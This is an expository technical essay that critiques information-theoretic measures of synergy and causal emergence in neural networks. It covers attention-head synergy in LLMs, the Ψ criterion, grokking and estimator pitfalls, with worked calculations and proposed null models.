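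In the last experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained only some of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics. They updated the synergistic core, the redundant heads or a random subset, using either *supervised fine-tuning*, which teaches a model to imitate example solutions, or *reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for its own successful attempts. Each reinforcement-learning condition had five runs of 5,000 steps, and each run's score was the highest that any of its six checkpoints achieved on a benchmark of competition mathematics.

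With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic core worked best. Its advantage, measured by *Hedges' g* (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs), was about 1.4 over random heads and 5.0 over redundant heads. These are large effects by the usual standards, but a large g can correspond to a small difference in accuracy. If the typical spread were 0.2 percentage points, a g of 5 would be a difference of one point. With only five runs per condition, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the g of 1.4 is about 0 to 2.8, so the advantage over random heads could be very small.

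Under supervised fine-tuning, the three conditions did not differ significantly. Riedl and Rosas suggest that this contrast with reinforcement learning arises because reinforcement is needed to unlock synergistic representations. The larger of the two reinforcement-learning effects comes from comparing mostly middle layers with mostly outer ones, and middle layers might respond better to this kind of training for reasons other than synergy. The study left out the *multilayer perceptrons*, the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time and contain a large share of a model's weights, so it covers only some of the places where synergy might be.

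### A criterion for causal emergence

The core study measured synergy between pairs of heads. A claim of *causal emergence* concerns a coarse description of the whole system, V, such as an average, a total or a pattern. It holds that V carries information about the future that the parts taken singly do not. A common test compares how well V predicts itself with how well the parts predict it:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σₖ I(Xₖ now; V later)

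The sum runs over all the parts Xₖ. Without synergy, the parts together could carry no more information about V's future than the sum of what each carries alone. V is calculated from the parts, so a positive Ψ means that some of V's information about its own future is synergistic. The test needs no redundancy measure and can detect synergy among any number of parts.

The ideal case is ten bits that change at random, except that the number of ones always stays odd or always stays even. If V is this *parity*, it predicts its own future perfectly and no single bit gives any information about it, so Ψ = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

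If each of the ten units also has a copy of the same random bit, which never changes, and V includes both the parity and this shared bit, then V carries 2 bits about its future. Each unit carries 1 bit, the shared one, and the sum counts it ten times, so Ψ falls to 2 − 10 = −8 bits, although the parity is exactly as synergistic as before. A negative Ψ therefore does not show whether there is emergence. Riedl and Rosas warn of this and recommend considering a version of Ψ that corrects for redundancy.

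Ψ can also be positive in a system that few people would call emergent. If two fair coins are tossed and left on the table, and V is the number of heads, then V carries 1.5 bits about its own future. Each coin carries 0.5 bits about V's future, so Ψ is 0.5 bits. It is positive because knowing the total requires knowing both coins, even though the coins never affect each other.

Riedl applied the test to groups of language models, in an experiment that Riedl and Rosas summarize. Ten copies of a model each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The models did not know the group's size or the others' proposals, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. V was the gap between the group's total and the target. Ψ was significantly above zero after a correction for estimation bias, and so was a pairwise measure of synergy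 that used MMI.

Like the number of heads, the group's error is a total minus a constant. Each model also responds to feedback about the total, so the current error should predict the next one better than any single proposal does. The same should be true of a group of simple programs that lower their numbers when the total is too high. The positive Ψ therefore fits the definition of emergence but is not by itself evidence of sophisticated cooperation. Riedl compared the results with a model of how strongly each series depends on its own past, which addresses part of this concern.

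The differences between conditions are more informative, because all the groups played the same game. In one condition, Riedl told the agents to think about what the others might do. A measure of how strongly groups of three agents shared information about the error rose sharply in that condition, but was indistinguishable from zero without the instruction. Synergy and redundancy together predicted how well a group performed, but neither did alone.

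### Information emergence between layers

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, use a different definition of emergence and treat the layers of a model as time steps. For a text of T tokens, they calculate

E = I(h_macro at this layer; h_macro at the next) − average over tokens of I(h_micro at this layer; h_micro at the next)

Here h_macro is the model's list of activations for the last token, which can depend on the entire text. The values of h_micro come from separate runs in which the model receives only one token. Chen and colleagues call E *information emergence* and interpret it as the model's ability to extract meaning from a sequence.

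E resembles Ψ but lacks its justification. Ψ subtracts the information that all the parts carry about the future of the whole. E subtracts the average information that each token carries about its own next state, so it can be positive without any synergy. For example, two independent coins recorded side by side carry 2 bits together and an average of 1 bit each, which gives E = 1.

To estimate mutual information, Chen and colleagues train a second neural network, f, on pairs of activations x and y from neighbouring layers. The network learns to give high scores to matched pairs, which come from the same text, and low scores to mismatched ones. The estimate, here in nats, is

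average of f(x,y) over matched pairs − ln[average of exp(f(x,y)) over mismatched pairs]

With unlimited data, this expression never exceeds the true mutual information, and equals it for the best possible f. Chen and colleagues found that the method needs more than 300,000 texts. They analysed GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL, Gemma and OpenLlama models with up to about 3 billion weights.

Some of the texts were lists of countries, such as "France, Mexico, Egypt, Russia,". The dataset included all 303,600 ordered lists of four different countries from a set of 25. The estimates rose whenever a new country appeared and hardly changed at the commas. Chen and colleagues concluded that each new example makes the model more certain of what the text means.

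There is a simpler explanation. A transformer reading a text is a deterministic network, so two of its layers cannot share more information than the text itself contains. After one country there are 25 possible texts, or log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits. A comma adds no information, because every list has one in the same place. The next country raises the number of possibilities to 600, or 9.23 bits. This table compares the limits with the published estimates:

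| Countries so far | Possible lists | Maximum information (bits) | Estimate for GPT-2 XL | Estimate for OpenLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4.64 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| 2 | 600 | 9.23 | 9.46 | 9.47 |
| 3 | 13,800 | 13.75 | 15.32 | 15.29 |
| 4 | 303,600 | 18.21 | 28.44 | 52.28 |

(Chen and colleagues label these values as information emergence. For a single token E should be zero, so the values are probably the first term of E alone. If the label is right, the first term was even larger than the table shows.)

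For one and two countries, the estimates closely follow the number of possible lists. From the third country on, they are clearly too high, and OpenLlama's last value is almost three times the maximum. A possible reason is that the published algorithm shuffles the activations only once to create the mismatched pairs, trains f for up to 10,000 rounds, and keeps the highest value. The network can therefore learn to give those particular mismatched pairs lower and lower scores, which can push the estimate above the true information.

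Chen and colleagues report that larger models generally have higher information emergence, and that the differences appear only after several examples. On the lists of countries, the models differed substantially only at the fourth country, where every estimate far exceeded the maximum. The exact value of E for the complete lists is 18.21 − 4.64, or about 13.6 bits, in any layer that keeps all the lists distinct, whether the model is large and trained or small with random weights.

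In ordinary sentences, the estimates rose with each token and levelled off around the sixth. For GPT-2 XL, they settled at roughly 17 to 18 bits. A sample of 300,000 distinct sentences has an entropy of log₂ 300,000 ≈ 18.2 bits, so the plateau may reflect the sample size rather than a point at which the meaning became clear.

Chen and colleagues also found that text by language models scored far higher than text by people. With GPT-2 XL as the measuring model, GPT-4's text scored about 39 and human text about 19. They attribute this to language models' tendency to choose probable words. But more predictable text has lower entropy, which would lower the exact mutual information, not raise it. The gap might still help to detect machine-written text, even if its cause is unknown.

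They also connect unstable estimates to errors. When GPT-2 XL had to continue a list with a new country, its accuracy rose to 88% after four examples, then fell to 22% after six because it began to repeat itself. The estimate and its variation both peaked after six examples, when the estimate reached 82 bits. A list of six countries can contain at most 26.9 bits, so the instability could come from the estimator rather than the language model.

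### Synergy before grokking

Experiments on *grokking* have tracked synergy in very small networks during training. In grokking, a network learns its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly generalizes. The standard example is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts, researchers have worked out the algorithm that some of these networks learn, which uses trigonometric identities. The parts of the network that carry it out form gradually during the long plateau, before test accuracy improves. A good *progress measure* makes such hidden changes visible.

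Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked for a progress measure that doesn't require working out the network's algorithm first. Their network adds two numbers modulo 97, so that 90 + 10 gives 3. It has one hidden layer of 250 ReLU neurons and learns from 40% of all possible sums. Neither number alone gives any information about the answer, so the task is a larger version of XOR. Clauw and colleagues measured the synergy among the neurons, rather than this synergy between the inputs.

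They used the *O-information*, a summary of the balance between redundancy and synergy in a group of n variables Z₁ to Zₙ:

Ω = (n − 2) H(Z) + Σⱼ [H(Zⱼ) − H(all the others)]

H(Z) is the entropy of the whole group. The O-information Ω is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy dominates. Three copies of a fair coin have Ω = 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1 bit, while two independent fair coins and their XOR have Ω = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1 bit. Unlike PID, the O-information has no target and needs no redundancy measure. But it measures only the net balance of redundancy and synergy, so it can be zero for a group with plenty of both, and it is always zero for a pair of variables.

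The measurement had three steps:

1. Sort the 250 neurons into ten clusters with similar activations.
2. Calculate Ω for every combination of two to ten clusters, 1,013 in all.
3. Take the lowest value as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy.

They calculated the entropies with a *Gaussian copula*, which replaces each variable's values with normally distributed ones in the same order and then works from the correlations. This estimator misses the synergy in two coins and their XOR, giving Ω = 0, because no two of the three variables correlate. It detects the synergy in two independent signals and their sum. Their curves therefore show only synergy that is detectable from correlations, for the most synergistic combination of neuron clusters at each moment.

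Clauw and colleagues trained five networks for each setting. With a weak penalty on large weights (*weight decay*), training went through five phases. At first, redundancy was high and synergy was low. Synergy then rose quickly while redundancy fell. Next, both fell, and then both rose. In the last phase, synergy fell and redundancy rose while test accuracy improved. They interpret this last phase as compression, in which the network drops interactions that are no longer useful, but they did not measure information about the input. With stronger weight decay, the phases in which both fell and then both rose disappeared, and the network generalized sooner.

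A small early peak in synergy preceded grokking in the networks that grokked. Networks with extreme weight decay did not grok and had lower synergy. Clauw and colleagues suggest that such a peak might predict grokking, but say that confirming this would require more models and statistical tests. Extreme weight decay impairs a network in many ways, so the low synergy might only be a symptom of that impairment.

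They also tried a causal test, in which they set all neurons except those with high synergy to zero and trained the remaining network alone. With strong weight decay, it grokked in fewer epochs than the full network. But in the settings where synergy had risen most directly, the neurons outside the synergistic group did not do much worse, so the test barely separates the effect of synergy from that of training a smaller network.

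Riedl and Rosas cite these results as partial support for their conjecture that grokking is a shift from redundancy to synergy. They predict that the shift happens abruptly at the moment of generalization. In the experiments by Clauw and colleagues, synergy rose before that moment and was falling while test accuracy improved, so the early change was in the predicted direction but came too soon.

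## Which weaknesses of the compression claim recur in synergy and emergence studies

The 2017 compression curves depended on the bins that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose, and their experiment could not show whether compression helped the network. Measures of synergy and emergence are sums and differences of mutual informations, so they can have similar problems. Some of the examples that follow are original calculations and are marked as such.

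### Dependence on noise

In a deterministic network with continuous inputs, I(X;T) usually becomes finite only when someone adds noise or bins, and its value then depends on how much noise they add. An original calculation shows that synergy can depend on noise in the same way. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and let Y be their sum plus noise of variance s². Then

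I(X₁,X₂;Y) = ½ log₂((2 + s²)/s²)

I(X₁;Y) = I(X₂;Y) = ½ log₂((2 + s²)/(1 + s²))

Under the minimum mutual information (MMI) measure, the redundancy equals the information from one source. The synergy is then the information from both sources minus the information from one:

Syn = ½ log₂((1 + s²)/s²)

| Noise variance s² | Both sources (bits) | One source (bits) | MMI synergy (bits) | Synergy if the redundancy were zero (bits) |
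|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 3.83 | 0.50 | 3.33 | 2.83 |
| 0.0001 | 7.14 | 0.50 | 6.64 | 6.14 |

The system adds two numbers in every row, and only the noise differs. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives a typical error of about 1, while predicting it from both X₁ and X₂ gives a typical error of s, so the advantage of knowing both grows without limit as s shrinks. The choice of redundancy measure matters much less here, because a single source never provides more than half a bit about Y.

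These large values are correct, because two precise sources together carry far more information about their sum than either does alone. But a system with 6.64 bits of synergy does not necessarily combine its inputs in a more sophisticated way than one with 0.5 bits.

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) measures synergy between attention heads without adding noise, which is an improvement on many of the compression studies. Whatever two heads' present activity cannot predict about their activity at the next token plays the role of noise instead. If a model picks its words partly at random, some of this unpredictability comes from the sampling settings, so repeating the analysis with different settings would be a useful test.

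Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ranked the heads within each model, and ranks do not change if noise affects all heads equally. But some heads may be steadier than others, and the earlier example of two unconnected units showed that steady signals alone can produce persistent synergy. To see how much, suppose that two heads have nothing to do with each other, and that each head's activity has a correlation of *a* with its own activity at the next token. If the signals are normally distributed, solving the equations of integrated information decomposition (ΦID) with MMI gives

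persistent synergy = −log₂(1 − a²)

This calculation, also original, gives 0.42 bits for a = 0.5 and 2.40 bits for a = 0.9. The persistent redundancy is zero in both cases, so steadier heads would rank as more synergistic.

A *null model* can test for this. It is a comparison dataset or network that keeps some features of the original but destroys the one researchers claim to have found. Here, researchers could shift one head's series of 100 values forward by 50 tokens, wrapping the end round to the start. Each head would keep almost the same correlation with its own past, but the two series would no longer line up. Any remaining synergy could not come from interaction between the heads at particular tokens.

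The random networks and early checkpoints in the core study cannot rule out this explanation, because training itself may make some heads steadier.

### Equivalent weights

In one of the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues studied, rescaling two sets of weights changed the measured information but not the network's output. Attention heads allow a similar change to their value matrix W_V and output matrix W_O. A head uses W_V to compute *value vectors* from the tokens, takes a weighted average of them, and uses W_O to convert that average into its contribution to the rest of the model.

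Let A be any invertible matrix. Replacing W_V with W_V A and W_O with A⁻¹W_O leaves the model's function unchanged, because the two changes cancel:

(W_V A)(A⁻¹W_O) = W_V W_O

(If several heads share a value matrix, as in many recent models, the same A has to apply to all of them.) But Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured a head's activity as the length, or L2 norm, of its vector before W_O, where the changes have not yet cancelled. In the following original example, the vector has two components and A doubles the first and halves the second:

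| Token | Original vector | Original norm | New vector | New norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 8) | 8.1 | (2, 4) | 4.5 |
| 2 | (4, 4) | 5.7 | (8, 2) | 8.2 |
| 3 | (5, 1) | 5.1 | (10, 0.5) | 10.0 |

The original norm falls from token to token, while the new one rises. The model produces the same text, but this head's measured relationship with other heads could change completely, and its synergy rank could change too.

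Many choices of A do not affect the results. Doubling both components doubles every norm, which leaves correlations and mutual information unchanged, and rotating the vector does not change its norm. Only an uneven stretch, like the one in the table, can change the shape of the series.

Trained weights are also not an arbitrary choice among equivalent sets. Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, discourages uneven stretches. Suppose the two columns of W_V and the two rows of W_O each have a squared length of 1, for a total of 4. After the change in the table, the total is 4 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 4 = 8.5. Weight decay would therefore favour the original weights, so their norms may be more meaningful than the algebra alone implies.

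The results for DeepSeek V2 Lite are also reassuring. Its units were experts, whose outputs enter the rest of the model without passing through another matrix of their own. Nothing there corresponds to the A in the example, yet the middle layers still ranked high on synergy. For attention heads, researchers could measure the norm after W_O, which does not depend on A. If the ranking stayed the same, this objection would be much weaker.

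### Bins and activation functions

*Effective information* measures how strongly one part of a system can affect another. Giulio Tononi used it in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), where he replaced the outputs of one group of elements with random noise and measured how much information another group's responses carried about that noise. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, applied the idea to neighbouring layers:

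1. Set every neuron in the first layer to an independent random value.
2. Calculate the resulting activations of the second layer.
3. Sort the activations of both layers into bins and calculate the mutual information between the layers.

The experimenter supplies the random values, so any information about them in the second layer must have come through the connections. The measure is therefore causal in a way that I(X;T) is not. It also does not depend on a particular dataset, which Marrow and colleagues considered an advantage over the information bottleneck. They argued that generalization concerns unfamiliar inputs, so a measure used to explain it should not depend on the familiar ones.

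In the first experiment, on a single connection between two neurons, effective information rose to a peak and then fell as the connection's weight increased. Varying the number of bins between 8 and 64 changed the height of the curve but not its shape. The weight at the peak depended on the activation function and was about 2.72 for the sigmoid, 1.31 for tanh and 1 for ReLU.

Marrow and colleagues attributed the fall to saturation. This makes sense for the sigmoid and tanh, but ReLU does not saturate for positive inputs. At any positive weight, it gives each positive input a different output, so the fall must come from the range the bins cover.

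For example, suppose two neurons have weights of 1 and 2, their inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their outputs are sorted into eight bins over that same range, with larger outputs going into the top bin. An original calculation gives 3 bits for the first neuron but only 1.7 bits for the second, because half the inputs produce outputs above 1. Critics questioned the 2017 curves because of the same mistake, in which a limit of the measurement looked like a limit of the neuron.

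Marrow and colleagues also responded to the theorem that mutual information is infinite in deterministic networks. They argued that the infinity assumes an infinite number of bins, and that effective information converges when the number of bins is finite. For a fixed set of bins, the estimate does converge with more samples. But in the ReLU example with a weight of 1, it converges to 3 bits for 8 bins, 4 bits for 16 and 6 bits for 64. This value grows without limit as the bins get finer, as the theorem implies.

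In one example, the supplement to the paper's preprint takes two layers of 30 neurons and adds up the information that each neuron in the first layer transmits to each neuron in the second. With enough bins and samples, this total settled at about the same value regardless of the exact number of bins. This is probably because the other 29 neurons in the first layer also have random values, so they act as noise that limits what any one neuron can transmit.

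The number of bins affects the paper's measure of joint effects, which is the effective information of the whole layer minus the sum of the effective information of its individual connections. When two neurons feed into one, each doubling of the number of bins adds about one bit to the information from both together but, once the bins are fine enough, almost nothing to the information from either one alone. The measured joint effect can therefore grow without limit as the bins get finer, just as synergy grew when the noise shrank.

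The experiments used two very small networks, one trained to classify irises from four measurements and the other to recognize the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST images reduced to 5 × 5 pixels. Effective information changed most when the training error fell fastest, and stayed roughly flat during overfitting. According to the preprint, the changes were broadly similar with tanh and ReLU, though the details differed. The link between changes in effective information and the speed of learning therefore depends less on the activation function than the 2017 compression phase did.

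Marrow and colleagues also found stronger joint effects in the MNIST networks and concluded that the harder task required more such effects. But those networks had larger layers, with 25 inputs compared with 4, so their raw values are not directly comparable.

The 25 inputs are also hard to estimate from. With only two bins per neuron, they have 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible joint states, but Marrow and colleagues used only 10 million samples. If the researchers counted joint states directly, many states would have appeared only once or not at all. The estimate could then level off well above the true value for those bins. The preprint shows convergence of the full measure only for layers of up to six neurons.

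Random activations also require a choice of distribution. *On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning* (2021) builds on effective information to decide which neurons to remove from a network, but replaces the uniform noise with Gaussian noise because the Gaussian resembles real data more closely. Both distributions maximize entropy, the uniform for a fixed range and the Gaussian for a fixed variance.

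### Short series and estimation bias

Estimates of mutual information from small samples tend to be too high, because unrelated variables almost always show some correlation by chance. Under a Gaussian model, if two present values are unrelated to two future values, the estimate from N independent samples averages about 2.9/N bits instead of zero. Each 100-token series in the core study provides 99 pairs of neighbouring time steps, so the bias would be about 0.03 bits. Averaging over many prompts makes the estimate less variable but does not remove the bias.

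A bias of this size may not matter, especially if it is equal for all heads and cancels out in the ranking. But a head's activity at one token often resembles its activity at the previous token, so the samples are not independent. If two unrelated signals each have a correlation of 0.9 between successive values, then by a standard approximation, 99 pairs are about as informative as 10 independent pairs for estimating the correlation between the signals. The chance contribution is then roughly ten times larger. Heads whose activity changes less from token to token would have more bias, so it would no longer cancel out.

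Longer series would help, and so would subtracting the average value from a null model that keeps each head's own correlations over time. This problem is more manageable than the formal limit on estimating large mutual informations, because pairs of heads, each reduced to a single number, have only four dimensions in total, and simple estimators can work well for them with enough data.

### The redundancy measure

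In his experiment with groups of language models, Riedl used both MMI and Williams and Beer's original redundancy measure. Using both is better than using one, but they share a weakness. For the record of two coins, both give one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, even though the coins are independent. Agreement between the two measures therefore can't rule out that a result depends on this weakness.

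Riedl and Rosas recommend a second measure "from a different family, able to disagree with the first". They suggest comparing MMI with BROJA on the two-coin example, where BROJA gives the natural answer of one unique bit per coin and no synergy.

This disagreement also affects their definition of emergence, which requires synergistic information about an outcome that matters. The record of two coins meets this condition under MMI but not under BROJA. MMI gives the largest synergy that the two-source equations allow, so a positive MMI value is weak evidence for synergy under other non-negative definitions, while a value of zero would rule out synergy under all of them.

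The choice of redundancy measure matters less when one source alone carries almost no information about the target, because redundancy is then almost zero under any non-negative measure. Riedl and Rosas apply this argument to a study of people who answered questions alone and with AI help. They focus on difficult questions that the AI could not answer by itself, and argue that improvement on these must be almost entirely synergistic.

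Their argument limits the dependence on the redundancy measure, but the AI's contribution is harder to isolate. An AI that gives a wrong final answer can still provide a useful fact or method in conversation. Its messages may therefore carry a lot of information about whether the person succeeds, even if its solo answers carry none.

### Correcting the emergence criterion

The emergence criterion Ψ compares how well the whole and its separate parts predict the whole's future, and it can be calculated without choosing a redundancy measure. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, who introduced the criterion in *Reconciling emergences* (2020), point out that a positive value is sufficient for emergence under any of the decompositions their theory allows. However, redundancy can keep the value from being positive even when emergence is present.

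Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, add back what Ψ subtracts too often. The simplest correction for a system of n parts is

corrected Ψ = Ψ + (n − 1) × (information shared by all the parts)

In the earlier example with ten units, a parity and a shared bit, Ψ was −8 bits because it subtracted the shared bit ten times. The correction adds back 9 × 1 = 9 bits, leaving the 1 bit from the parity. Further corrections do the same for information that only nine parts share, then eight, and so on, with adjustments to avoid double-counting.

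Sas and colleagues tested the method on groups of ten simulated birds and ten real fish. They used the group's centre of mass as the description of the whole and MMI as the redundancy measure:

| Group | Ψ | After the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated birds, no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Simulated birds, moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Fish, average of six recordings | −0.01 | 0.98 |

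Birds that did not avoid each other moved in a rigid, circling flock, so their movements were highly redundant. The original Ψ did not detect this flock's collective behaviour, but the corrected version did. With all the corrections, Ψ was higher for the rigid flock than for the flock with moderate avoidance, whereas the original Ψ had ranked them the other way round. Sas and colleagues had expected moderate avoidance to give the highest value, and they advise exploring more settings before drawing firm conclusions.

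The correction fixes a real problem, but it makes the result depend on a redundancy measure. It also never lowers Ψ, so it can reduce false negatives but not false positives. For example, two coins lying on a table do not interact, yet Ψ is 0.5 bits when V is the number of heads, and the correction with MMI raises it to 1 bit.

An original calculation gives a similar result for a larger system. Take ten particles that move independently, each with a correlation of 0.9 between its successive values, and let V be their average:

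1. V predicts its own next value with −½ log₂(1 − 0.81) = 1.20 bits.
2. Each particle predicts the next value of V with −½ log₂(1 − 0.081) = 0.06 bits, or 0.61 bits for all ten.
3. Ψ is therefore 1.20 − 0.61 = 0.59 bits.
4. The first correction adds 9 × 0.061 = 0.55 bits, for a total of 1.14 bits.

This is higher than the corrected value for the fish. The calculation shows that a value near 1 can occur without any interaction, but not that the fish result is false, because the particles differ from the fish in many ways. Combining the paths of fish from different recordings would provide a null model, since fish that were never in the tank together cannot have responded to one another.

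Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025), in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, found the same problem in a physical model. In large systems, Ψ was positive even when the parts did not interact. They interpret a positive sign as evidence of emergent or autonomous behaviour, but warn against treating the size of Ψ as the level of emergence. "Autonomous" reasonably describes the average of many independent particles, since its current value predicts its future better than any single particle does, but most readers would probably expect "emergent" to mean more than that.

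For groups of language models, a positive Ψ is therefore less informative than a comparison with groups whose members cannot respond to one another. This comparison is even more important for the corrected version, because it starts from a higher value.

### From correlation to cause

Synergy between recorded signals does not show that the parts work together. For example, two attention heads might both respond to a comma without affecting each other. *A Synergistic Perspective on Multivariate Computation and Causality in Complex Systems*, a review of these methods, warns that joint mutual information is not a causal measure. Measures with a direction in time can also reflect causal relationships poorly.

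The 2017 study did not test whether the compressed layers mattered more. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues went further by running ablation, noise and training experiments.

The random controls still do not separate the effect of synergy from the effect of position in the network. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues matched the number of parameters but do not describe matching the random heads by layer, and their appendix lists only the prompts. A better control would replace each synergistic head with a less synergistic one from the same layer. If removing the synergistic heads still did more damage, position could not explain the difference.

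Some evidence counts against the position explanation. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite several studies in which models lost little performance when researchers removed or skipped middle layers. If removing those layers does little harm, being in the middle would not by itself make a head important. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the small losses to the studies' use of tasks that require little integration of information.

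But their ablation prompts also include simple tasks, such as correcting a verb or subtracting 5 from 15. If their account is right, removing synergistic heads should hurt performance less on these prompts than on abstract or social ones. They could test this with the data they already collected by comparing the drop in performance across the six kinds of task.

The noise experiment disrupted the top 25% of heads by adding Gaussian noise to their query and output weights, but the paper does not report whether the noise was proportional to the size of each head's weights. If it was not, the noise would have disrupted heads with smaller weights proportionally more, whatever their synergy.

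The design of the training experiment also affects how its results can be interpreted. One condition trained the most synergistic half of the heads and another trained the most redundant half, so training one half meant leaving the other untrained. A random half would contain about half of the synergistic heads. Its results were apparently much closer to those of the synergistic half than to those of the redundant half, although effect sizes from different comparisons are only roughly comparable. Training only the early and late layers may therefore have been especially ineffective, which is a different finding from synergy being especially useful.

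Researchers could test synergy itself by removing heads separately and in pairs. Suppose that removing head 1 lowers accuracy by 2 points and removing head 2 lowers it by 3. If removing both lowers it by 5, their effects add up. If removing both lowers it by 12, either the model depends on an interaction between the heads, or the heads are redundant and each can stand in for the other. Researchers could then check whether the pairs with the most measured synergy also have the largest interactions, but they would need to separate joint computation from redundancy.

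### The case for information decomposition

Riedl and Rosas know about many of these difficulties but still think that claims of emergence should be based on partial information decomposition (PID). Their main argument is that "synergy" has no common definition. Researchers use it for interactions between attention heads, improved performance by teams of agents, and successful collaboration between people and AI, so they cannot compare claims about synergy or even disagree about them productively.

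Riedl and Rosas also contrast their definition with sudden improvements in benchmark scores as models grow, which others call emergent abilities. Some of those jumps disappear when researchers change the scoring method. Riedl and Rosas argue that synergy does not depend on how someone scores performance. This is true once the variables are fixed, but the choice of target can also change the result. For example, researchers may find synergy when the target is whether an answer is correct, but not when it is the answer's exact wording.

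One objection to separating redundant from synergistic information is that ordinary mutual information would be simpler. The reply is that mutual information combines the two, which have different consequences for a system. Redundant information can survive the loss of one component, while synergistic information may not. Another objection is that the O-information is easier to calculate. The reply is that researchers still need the distinction between redundancy and synergy to interpret the result.

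Riedl and Rosas therefore defend PID mainly as a vocabulary, not as a calculation that everyone must perform. The distinction can help researchers design better experiments even when they can't calculate every part of the decomposition. But their claim that PID makes emergence falsifiable holds only if researchers first agree on the parts, the target, the time interval and the redundancy measure. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not determine these choices.

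### What the reporting guidelines cover

Their 14 reporting guidelines are meant to make these choices visible. Researchers who follow them give reasons for each choice and try other units, targets and redundancy measures. They also use a method that reproduces the expected answers for simple examples such as XOR and AND. They may depart from a guideline if they explain why.

Riedl and Rosas also ask researchers to state what a null model keeps and what it destroys. For time series, they recommend *block shuffling*, which cuts a series into segments and rearranges them. For other data they suggest shuffling the rows or using a functional null, which simulates data from a simpler explanation. Each null model tests a different claim:

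| Null model | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The architecture | Everything the model learned |
| Separate block shuffling of each series | Each unit's behaviour within short segments | The timing between units |
| Independent simulated series | Each unit's dependence on its own past | All interaction between units |
| Synergy values shuffled among heads in a layer | The average of each layer | Differences between heads in the same layer |

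The last null model would also help test the claim that networks of synergy and redundancy in language models resemble those in the brain. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that the redundancy network was more *modular* than the synergy network, meaning it divided more clearly into separate groups. But redundancy was concentrated in the early and late layers. If redundancy is strongest between nearby heads, that layout alone would produce two separate groups. Shuffling values within layers would show whether individual heads contribute anything to the pattern.

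The guidelines cover some of the weaknesses much better than others:

| Weakness | What Riedl and Rosas recommend | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on noise | Normalize comparisons and use a matched null model | Repeating the analysis at several noise levels |
| Equivalent weights | Justify the units and try an alternative | Checking that the result survives changes that leave the model's function intact |
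| Bins and activation functions | Report the bins and the number of possible values | Checking whether the range of the bins produces the result |
| Bias and redundancy measures | Correct for bias, report the effective sample size and use two different measures | False positives in the corrected Ψ |
| Causal claims | Intervene, and distinguish behaviour from mechanism | Matching control heads by layer |

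Normalization reduces the dependence on noise but does not remove it. Dividing the MMI synergy by the total information stops it from growing without limit, but in the example of the two added sources, the ratio still rises from 63% to 87% when only the noise variance changes, from 1 to 0.01.

Riedl and Rosas also describe an evidence ladder with five rungs: detecting synergy, localizing it, identifying its causal role, controlling it and predicting new results. They credit the core study with evidence for the first four. It is reasonable to say that the study detects and localizes synergy if "synergy" refers to the chosen measure. Evidence for the causal role and for controlling synergy would require control heads matched by layer.
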